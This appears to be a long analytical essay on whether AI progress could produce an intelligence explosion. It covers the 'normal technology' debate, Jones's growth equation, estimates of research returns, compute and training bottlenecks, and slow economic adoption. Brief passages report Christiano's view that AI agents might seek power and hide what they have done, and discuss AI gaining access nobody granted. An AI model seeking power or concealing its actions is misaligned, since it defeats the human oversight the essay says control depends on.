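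In their other main argument, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago, but can do vastly more because of tools, accumulated knowledge and institutions. A very clever AI would likewise need money, equipment and permission to act. People can decide how much of each to give it, limit its access, monitor what it does and cut it off if it misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of supervision to become a large part of human work.

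They made some testable predictions. They doubted that AI would do much better than trained people with simple tools at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought the limit in both cases came from the world rather than from a lack of intelligence. Some events, for example, are too random for any forecaster to predict.

Narayanan and Kapoor later extended the argument in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, which they named after the essay. In May 2025 they argued that AGI is not a milestone, because no threshold of capability will lead to sudden effects. In July they asked whether AI could even slow science down, if scientists use it to produce more papers without making more progress.

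Late in 2025 they also published a joint statement with several of the people behind *AI 2027*. Both sides agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrived, and that strong AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it soon. This concession reduces much of the dispute to whether such a system is coming soon.

The label itself has caused confusion. A legal scholar who reviewed the essay in Jotwell, an online journal, predicts that people will misread the word "normal". The scholar also points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and misinformation. Lobbyists who quote the essay against all regulation therefore go well beyond what it supports.

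### The reply, and how to tell who is right

*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) accepts much of Narayanan and Kapoor's economic forecast, conceding that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labor market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But it rejects their conclusion that AI resembles past technologies, arguing that they infer this too quickly from AI's gradual effects. Something unprecedented could also have gradual effects at first.

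A more serious difficulty is that AI companies don't have to wait for anyone else to adopt their products. A hospital may need ten years to reorganise around a new model, but the company that made the model can use it in research without a regulator's approval. If automated research leads to much more capable AI, nearly all the acceleration could happen before the slow stages begin.

Dwarkesh Patel, who long expected slower progress, now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026). When a reader objected that AI was achieving nothing comparable in his own job, Patel agreed that current models lack basic abilities to learn, which makes them less productive (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026). He doesn't think a system like GPT-6 can automate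 all office work. An office worker's disappointment with AI may therefore be justified but still be weak evidence about AI research.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research has slow stages too. Experiments take time, and an AI that excels in a data centre may still know little about running a factory or winning an election. Christiano told Patel that an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could still leave humans very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. Neither side has seen such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption is convincing for hospitals, courts and most businesses, but much less so for the few companies that build AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that people will keep control, but that depends on those companies using the limits the two describe.

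Even a convinced gradualist can think a fast takeoff is likely enough to prepare for. The researcher Ege Erdil's median forecast for full automation is around 2040, but he sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, puts that chance above 50%. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the two didn't consider this a huge difference and agreed that society needs a plan in either case.

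The normal-technology view would be much less plausible if AI research sped up several times over after companies automated it, and the new systems were also far better at work outside coding and mathematics. It would also be less plausible if AI forecasters beat the best human teams by a wide margin, or if armies and hospitals handed over high-stakes decisions within a year or two of AI becoming able to make them. An AI that gained money or access that nobody had given it, and kept them despite efforts to stop it, would be even stronger evidence against the view. Christiano thinks public evidence from recent incidents already shows that AI agents might seek power and hide what they have done, though an attempt that people catch and stop is weaker evidence against the view than one that succeeds.

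Slow adoption in ordinary businesses is not currently evidence for one side over the other, because Narayanan and Kapoor predict it and so does anyone who expects the most dramatic progress to happen first inside a few AI companies.

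## Whether each advance in AI speeds up the next

If the fastest progress happens inside a few AI companies, its speed depends on two opposing effects. Better AI supplies more research labour, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. People who expect an intelligence explosion and people who doubt it usually weigh these effects with the same equation, and disagree mostly about the numbers to put into it.

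### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. Applied to AI, it is:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is software efficiency. If a company can match last year's performance with a third of the computing power, A has tripled. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

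λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. It is normally lower, because people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. With λ at 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. β (beta) measures how quickly good ideas run out. AI researchers have already removed duplicated text from their training data, for example, and they can't make that gain again.

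Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ L^λ A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays fixed, this rate falls as A rises, so software improves by a smaller percentage each year. Economists have found this pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research effort.

Automation changes the result because L then depends on A. If AI does all the research, labour equals the computing power that runs the AI researchers, C, multiplied by their efficiency. A company that halves the computing power each AI researcher needs can run twice as many on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives:

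dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now δ C^λ A^(λ−β). With C fixed, progress accelerates if λ is larger than β, because every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate. If λ is smaller than β, progress slows. If they are equal, efficiency grows exponentially.

Researchers usually write this condition as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the returns to research effort, or the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. At r = 1.5, two doublings of effort bring three doublings of efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce, so the workforce grows by a larger factor than the cumulative research effort.

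Ord uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of the ratio λ/β. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, but they generally differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2. The published estimates discussed below are all of the ratio.

### Two worked cases

If λ is still 0.6 and β is 0.4, and efficiency first doubles in six months, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Each doubling therefore takes 13% less time than the one before, so the second takes 5.2 months and the third 4.5. After about three and a half years, progress is ten times as fast as at the start. A few months later the equation gives infinite efficiency, which nobody treats as a literal prediction.

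If λ falls to 0.3 while β stays at 0.4, r is 0.75. Each doubling then takes 7% longer than the last, so the eleventh takes twice as long as the first. Even without an explosion, the first ten doublings take only seven years and make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference λ − β determines how sharply. Chan and colleagues used a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01 to estimate that progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. Their r is about 1.4, slightly lower than in the first case above, but their λ − β is almost twice as large. If efficiency initially doubled every 4.5 months, as they assume, progress in the first case would take about 31 months to become ten times faster.

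A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, since it means doubling the researchers would more than double the pace. Ho and Whitfill (2025) report this figure in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* but call such values unrealistic. They say the data can't determine λ and β separately, though they hope the ratio is more reliable. If λ is 1 and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, so the estimate of a year and a half is probably too short even if r is right.

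An explosion also depends on how much further software can improve. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, because computation has physical limits. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that software could still improve by 6 to 16 factors of ten after AI takes over the research. In the first worked case, efficiency has to rise by five factors of ten before progress is ten times as fast. If only six are available, the explosion would be nearly over by then. With the numbers that Chan and colleagues use, efficiency has to rise only a few hundredfold to reach the same speed.

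### Estimates of r

AI does not yet do all the research, so researchers estimate r from years when humans did nearly all of it. When efficiency and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency doubled six times while effort doubled four times, r was 1.5.

Ho and Whitfill applied this idea to language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. They used the number of published papers to measure research effort and took the speed of software progress from earlier studies. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models was 1.89, with a 90% range of 1.07 to 3.21, the only one of the three ranges entirely above 1. The estimate for computer vision was 1.26, with a range of 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning had the widest range, from 0.38 to 2.71.

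Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. The Transformer, for instance, relies on a technique inspired by computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the work behind it. If the missing work grew more slowly than the count, the true r is higher than the estimate. Ho and Whitfill also had only one average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume it was constant.

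Chan and colleagues say that r may be lower than the historical figures if the stock of chips is fixed. Companies were using much more computing power every year, and some of the gains that researchers credit to software may have depended on that growth. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, and including them would raise r.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure that doesn't depend on papers, combining the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power since late 2022 and giving computing power two-thirds of the weight. By their figures, these inputs grew slightly faster than software efficiency, which puts r just under 1. It would be lower still if a fixed supply of chips limited experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that λ > β is the right test only if extra labour can readily replace the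 computing power used for experiments.

Computer chess has unusually good data, because rating lists record how strong each program was. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated an r of 0.83 for it, with a range of about 0.53 to 1.12. A chess program is very different from a language model, so this is weak evidence about AI research. Still, the field with the best measurements has a central estimate below 1, which counts somewhat against the explosion argument. All these estimates together make an r above 1 quite plausible, but they are also compatible with 0.7.

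The ratio describes a world where AI already does all the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives a condition that also applies before then. Progress sustains its own acceleration if a 1% gain in efficiency raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1%. That increase in speed includes the effects of every route by which better software leads to still better software, including through more capable AI.

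They then express this condition in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain has been roughly 9% per point since coding agents appeared, so the loop is not yet strong enough. But they think it has been getting stronger, and they don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

### More researchers or better ones

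When L is the number of AI researchers, Jones's equation implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. According to the equation, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Radford. Ord has a similar concern and calls the process a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He sees the equation as a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI smarter.

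Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, divides research into many tasks, all of which need doing. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a given amount of computing power does on those tasks. He finds that an intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and that a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

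If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks ever faster, but the remaining work still has to wait for humans. If only capability improves, AI takes on more tasks, but the company gets no more AI labour and has to spread the same computing power across all of them. Efficiency gains are like population growth in an economy because they increase the number of workers.

Each condition has its own r, and both must be above 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth of inference efficiency (how cheaply a finished model runs) by the yearly growth of staff at leading laboratories and gets 1.07. At that value, doubling the research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed for progress to keep its pace.

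Capability is harder to measure, since nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks and which of them AI can do. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He credits 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks, using the times that skilled people needed for METR's test tasks. By his estimate, each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only humans could do before.

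This gives capability returns of 3.45, which means that doubling the research effort raises the limit that human-only tasks place on research about elevenfold. On these numbers, AI is learning new research tasks easily fast enough for an explosion, but its efficiency is improving barely fast enough.

The uncertainty is very large. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values for his inputs. The 95% range was 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency returns and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability returns. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Only efficiency was too slow in 37%, only capability was too slow in 7%, and both were too slow in 7%. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges he chose to cover the published evidence, most of which is poor.

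The capability estimate of 3.45 rests on little data and depends heavily on its assumptions. Tadepalli's figure for how work is divided among long tasks comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while real research projects can take months. If he includes every task longer than an hour, the same method implies capability returns of about 1.4. They would fall to about 0.5 if we also assume that extra work on one task cannot make up for a shortage on another.

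The model also leaves out two things that matter to people who expect a sharp takeoff. It treats an AI with far better research taste than any human as only a more efficient worker, although *AI 2027* gets most of its later acceleration from taste. Tadepalli also assumes that humans always keep some tasks. If AI took over every task, progress would no longer have to wait for human work, so the capability condition would no longer matter. Whether progress accelerated would then depend on efficiency, where his estimate is closest to 1.

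### How fast software is becoming more efficient

The rate of efficiency progress influences Tadepalli's result more than any other input. Learning its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens, while learning all five of his other inputs would remove only 24%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

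His figure is a weighted average of four estimates, with half the weight on *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). *The Price of Progress* tracked the cost of running a model that reaches a given benchmark score. For leading models, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, but cheaper chips and competition account for part of that. To isolate software progress, the paper looked at open models, which anyone can download and run, and subtracted the gains from hardware. The remaining gain was 3.2-fold a year on a set of graduate-level science questions.

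Tadepalli divides the other half equally among three studies of training. Two of them, on language models and image recognition, found that the computing power needed for a given result halved every eight or nine months. In the third, Hans Gundlach and a different group of colleagues retrained older models with and without particular innovations. They could account for a nearly 7,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023, but almost all of it came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. Only a 2.6-fold gain, or about 9% a year, was independent of size.

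Other estimates are much higher, including the sixfold yearly gain that Ho and colleagues found. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least training compute up to that point. On that measure, the compute needed to reach a given level fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year.

Dividing each rate by Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, about 2.4-fold a year, gives a rough idea of how much depends on the choice:

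| Measure of software progress | Gain per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Training gains that don't depend on size, 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Small models from public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold | 0.7 |
| Training image-recognition models | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Pretraining language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Running open models, with hardware gains removed | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
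| Training compute for a given capability, by Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.1 |
| Least training compute for a given capability, by MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | 3.2–4.8 |

The last column is only an illustration, especially for the older periods, when staff may have grown at a different rate. But it shows why people can use the same equation and reach opposite conclusions. Tadepalli's own result depends heavily on one study. If he left out the 9% estimate and kept the relative weights of the others, his efficiency returns would rise from 1.07 to about 1.26.

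Some of these studies disagree because they measure different things. Tadepalli needs figures on the cost of running AI, since that determines how many AI researchers a company can run, but most of the evidence concerns the cost of training it. These costs can change separately. For example, a company can spend more on training to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run. The saving then looks like the result of better software, even though it came from extra computing power.

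The highest estimates probably overstate how fast laboratories discover new methods. A company that matches last year's best model can copy published techniques and train on the answers of stronger models, which is easier than improving on the best models. The 9% figure is probably too low. A laboratory with a huge but fixed stock of chips could still run large experiments, so it would benefit from many methods that work only at scale and miss only the extra gains from even larger runs. A rate between twofold and sixfold a year seems most likely, but that leaves r anywhere from 0.8 to 2.1.

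The leading laboratories could narrow this range, because they know what it cost them to train and run their models. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the laboratories among the biggest unknowns. They also ask how companies divide their research spending and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Without those figures, fast progress wouldn't be enough to determine r. If efficiency grew sixfold a year only because research effort also grew sixfold, r would be 1.

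### How long each round takes

Jones's equation also treats research as continuous, so that every small gain immediately speeds up the search for the next. Ho and Whitfill point out that, by this logic, a company with infinitely many copies of Alec Radford would make infinite progress in five minutes. In reality, the copies would have to wait for their experiments to finish.

Ord therefore divides progress into rounds, each lasting one generation time. He asks when growth could reach a vertical asymptote, a date by which it would exceed every finite level. In the usual equation, this happens whenever r is above 1.

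It is much harder for AI capability to reach infinity by a finite date if it improves in rounds. If every round takes at least a week, only a limited number can finish before any given date. Each round may bring an enormous improvement, but a limited number of finite gains can't add up to infinity. An asymptote is possible only if the time each round takes shrinks towards zero.

The time each round takes also has to shrink fast enough. If the first round takes two years and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into four years. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which AI researchers kept doubling the speed of the chips they ran on. But if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long, and the hundredth takes a hundredth as long, the total time still grows without limit and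 there is no asymptote. When rounds do shorten fast enough, even very small gains per round are enough, as long as their sum has no finite limit.

Growth that happens in rounds never reaches infinity, but it can still be very fast. Suppose an AI's ability starts at 2 and each round adds the square of its current level. Its ability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and then to more than three million in the fourth round. If each round takes three months, this takes a year. Under the continuous version of the same rule, ability reaches infinity in about six weeks.

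Even in a continuous equation, growth can be faster than exponential without an asymptote. Ord's example is dA/dt = A log(A), where the growth rate rises with the logarithm of A. When A goes from a thousand to a million, the growth rate doubles, whereas it would quadruple in the first worked case, where it rises with A^0.2. Ord thinks the logarithmic equation could apply if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the number of colleagues grew. Growth of this kind is rare among continuous equations, but Ord expects it by default when research comes in rounds that can't become arbitrarily short.

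He considers it very unlikely that generation times can get close to zero. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks, in seconds. But the scaffold is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and the gains from rewriting it would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Better pretraining takes months, and developing a new way of manufacturing chips can take decades.

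Ord thinks an explosion could therefore go through several phases. Progress accelerates while AI shortens each round of improvement, becomes a faster but steady exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and finally levels off. If every round doubled efficiency and the rounds shortened from six months to one, yearly progress would rise from fourfold to about 4,000-fold and then stop accelerating. For anyone trying to keep up, how fast progress became would matter far more than whether the curve had an asymptote.

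*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. It adapts the reproduction number used in the study of epidemics, which is how many people each patient infects. In this model, the number measures how much further improvement each gain in AI produces by the next round, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. Above 1, gains build on one another. If the number is 1.5 and a round takes six months, this feedback can multiply an initial gain by at most 2.25 in a year. More chips or staff can bring growth closer to that limit, but only shorter rounds or stronger feedback can raise the limit.

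In Burtsev's simplest model, more chips and staff speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Rapid progress therefore doesn't prove that AI is driving its own acceleration, and a loop that has just become self-amplifying might look like ordinary growth for a while. Ord also warns against reading too much into a short record. If an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, progress would be accelerating but need not lead to an asymptote. Returns above 1 over a limited period are evidence for an explosion but not proof, because the returns may change later. He suggests requiring leading laboratories to report their generation times.

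Burtsev also considers laboratories that learn from one another. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of only 0.7, but each also gains 0.5 from every improvement the other makes, the number for the pair is 1.2. Together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. An estimate of r for a single laboratory may therefore miss some of the feedback, and how much it misses depends on how quickly ideas spread between rivals.

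## What could hold progress back in laboratories and in the economy

Progress at an AI company with millions of AI researchers and an r above 1 could still slow because the company lacks chips, has to wait for new models to train, or depends on people for work that AI can't do. Even if none of this stops progress inside the company, the rest of the economy may take much longer to change.

### Can more researchers make up for too few chips?

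Economists use the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. A company that wants to do the same research for the least money will use more computing power per researcher, and σ is the percentage by which that ratio rises. The company can easily swap one for the other if σ is 3, but can't swap them at all if σ is zero, just as a taxi firm can't make up for a missing car by hiring another driver.

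A software-driven explosion depends on how much adding researchers raises research output when the number of chips stays the same. The table shows the factor by which output rises, using the formula that Whitfill and Wu adopt, with equal weight on researchers and computing power.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
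| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 |

If σ is 0.5, output can at most double, however many researchers the company adds. Every σ below 1 implies a ceiling. Once AI labour has pushed research close to the ceiling, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves, which means a negative β in Jones's equation. But then a fixed team of humans would eventually produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible. If σ is above 1, there is no ceiling, and the usual test of whether r exceeds 1 applies.

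The test is harder to pass if the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is exactly 1. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli uses Ryan Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Ten times the labour with the same compute then makes progress 3.5 times as fast, and r has to exceed about 1.8 for an explosion. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of r is just above that threshold for language models, at 1.89, but below it for computer vision, at 1.26.

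To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and computing power. They looked at how the companies changed their mix of chips and people as chips got cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate uses raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, which means researchers can replace chips quite easily. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its leading model, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments.

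Both answers come from the same purchases. Chips became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their research money on them. If we count raw computing power, the companies appear to have switched to the cheaper input. But the leading models grew faster than chip prices fell, so full-size experiments became more expensive. If computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the leading model needs a hundred times as much, a full-size experiment costs ten times more. If we count full-size experiments instead, the companies spent a growing share on something that was getting more expensive, as people do when they have no substitute for it.

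Neither answer is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing power, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The second version therefore assumes that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they admit that its estimate could be "badly wrong". The first version has better data but fails a simple check. If raw computing power were the right measure, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed σ, but it lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero.

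### How large the experiments have to be

Chan and colleagues think the evidence on computing power is mixed because nobody knows how well small experiments predict what works at full scale. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small tests in some cases. If AI learned to get as much from tests a tenth of the present size, the same chips could run ten times as many. Whitfill and Wu assume that the ability to learn from small tests stays constant, so even their pessimistic estimate doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion in which AI gets much better at it.

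Small tests can mislead, though. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments that compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older network design it replaced. The Transformer was about 6 times as efficient at about 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17, and the researchers extrapolated a 91-fold advantage at the size of the original 2017 model. Someone who ran only the smallest test would have chosen the right design but badly underestimated its advantage. Small tests would also miss methods that are useless or harmful at small sizes but help at larger ones.

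Because methods like these help more in larger training runs, past progress slightly overstates how quickly efficiency would improve with a fixed number of chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 3×10^25 operations. Its methods from the year before would have needed 10^26 operations to match that model, so the new methods appear 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tested both sets of methods at last year's size, 10^25 operations, the gain might be only 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that laboratories compare their methods every few months, too short a time for growth in computing power to distort the result much. He concludes that this effect would probably slow a software intelligence explosion only slightly, though only the companies have the data to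 check.

In a December 2026 article about how a leading laboratory made its recent progress, Kaplan writes that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. He even thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any one training run, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Yet he also calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since companies use so much of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The final training run can use fairly little computing power even if finding the right way to do it took a great deal. His account therefore doesn't show that algorithms would have improved as fast with fewer chips.

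It does suggest that labs can run more full-size experiments than Whitfill and Wu's second version implies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic probably had the equivalent of more than a million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If training achieved 40% of that, a million of them would complete 10^26 operations in about three days. Anthropic uses many of its chips to serve customers, but with a fraction of the rest it could still run dozens of experiments close to that size each year. That would greatly help a human research team, but millions of AI researchers would be severely short of experiments unless they could test most ideas at a much smaller scale.

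Tadepalli's simulations, in which an explosion happened 49% of the time, model the chips that run AI researchers but not the chips that run their experiments. If experiments turn out to be a tight bottleneck, including them would lower that share.

### Waiting for models to train

A better training method doesn't improve the AI workforce until a company has trained a model with it, so training time sets a minimum on how long each new generation takes. Suppose a company spends six months on research for each new model and then three months training it. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the total falls from nine months to 3.6, so the company produces new models only 2.5 times as fast. Even if the research took no time, each model would still take three months.

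A company can overlap its training runs, so that the time between new models is shorter than the time each one takes to train. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had internal models in August, September and November 2026 that scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on its internal capability index. But training time still slows progress, because the discoveries of a model that finishes training in September come too late to shape most of a run that began in July.

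Companies can also keep improving a model after pretraining. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released between June 2024 and February 2025, had almost identical pretraining losses, but their scores on the same index rose from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5. Most of that improvement therefore probably came from later training. Chan and colleagues mention this as a possible way to avoid long training runs, but say nobody knows how much it can improve a model.

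More efficient methods help too, though a company has to divide the gain between better models and faster training. If training becomes four times as efficient, the company can train a much better model in the usual three months, or match the old one in about three weeks. It could also double its effective compute and finish in six weeks.

Using more chips on one run is the other obvious remedy. On the same assumptions as before, 100,000 H100s would need about a month for 10^26 operations, and 300,000 would need about ten days. Adding chips helps only up to a point, because a model learns in steps and each step starts from the result of the last. In reinforcement learning, if a model practises on tasks that take it a day, the company also has to wait a day to see how each attempt turned out.

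Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these delays would slow an intelligence explosion. The delays seem more likely to limit its top speed than to prevent it. A company that cut the time for each generation to three weeks could still complete 17 generations in a year.

### Work that AI can't do yet

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones, who introduced the 1995 growth equation, and Christopher Tonetti give the most developed argument that unautomated work will hold growth back. They treat production as a set of tasks that are all essential. They also use the symbol σ, but for how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set it below 1, so output depends mostly on the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links.

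Suppose a project has ten steps and each takes one person a day. AI then makes nine of them a hundred times faster. The project now takes about 1.1 days instead of ten, so it goes nine times as fast. If AI made those nine steps instantaneous, the speed-up would only rise to ten, because someone still has to spend a day on the last one. In Jones and Tonetti's formula this is the case where σ is 0.5:

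1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀

Y is the number of projects finished per day, and each numbered Y is the number of times per day that a worker or machine can complete one of the ten steps. Each step can be completed once per day at the start, so a project takes ten days and Y is one-tenth. Even if the other nine steps become much faster, Y can't exceed 1 while the tenth still takes a day.

History gives this argument some support. The Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) cites Jones's observation that the computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s, but the person using it is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Faster machines helped most when people found new tasks for them. Jones and Tonetti estimate that 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023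 would not have happened if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, even if the machines they already used had kept improving.

The same finding supports the reply to their argument, because if the gains come from automating more tasks, a technology that automates them very quickly could produce very large gains. Tadepalli gives a formula for the ceiling inside a research laboratory. If AI can do a share α of the tasks and has all the computing power it could use on them, the most research that L people can produce with its help is L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)). He uses a σ of 0.61. With 90% of tasks automated, research output could rise to about 370 times what the people would produce alone, and with 95%, to about 2,200 times. The ceiling is this high partly because people whose work AI has taken over can move to the remaining tasks. If σ were zero, the two figures would be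 10 and 20 times.

An explosion depends on whether the ceiling rises faster than research gets harder. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2026 model of software, hardware and the wider economy. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises it, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. This is possible in principle, but as Chan and colleagues note, nobody has measured how much the tasks not yet automated would slow everything else.

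Jones and Tonetti don't rule out an explosion either, though they call the one they simulate "notably slow". They simulated the future under two assumptions about the pace of automation. If AI continues the broad historical pattern, American growth speeds up for at least the next 50 years but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, once the last weak links are gone.

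These dates depend on the assumption that AI will automate tasks no faster than the fastest industry did in the past, and people who expect a sharp takeoff reject that assumption. The historical estimates are also rough. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks businesses had automated in each period, and they call this measurement "heroic". Their argument is much stronger for a whole economy, which includes nursing and construction, than for an AI laboratory, where nearly all the work happens on computers. A laboratory could remove its last weak links decades before the economy did.

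In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI but bring the risks sooner, because damaging one link can break the whole chain. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would leave most of the economy's bottlenecks in place, yet someone could use it to attack the financial system.

### How far adoption has got

Individuals have adopted AI very quickly, but businesses have been slower. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from 100 million in 2023. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures cited in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year,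 but only 16% use it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

The national figures show no productivity boom. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, but *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, 2026) attributed the upward revision to that figure partly to business investment driven by AI. Building a data centre raises output immediately, even if using it makes no one more productive.

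Slow adoption is only one possible reason for this. AI may also be worse at most jobs than its best results suggest, or it may speed up only part of a job. Programming is a good field for telling these explanations apart, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to code) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise. So a determined company can change how it works quite quickly. But developers who have to produce twice as many pull requests might propose smaller ones.

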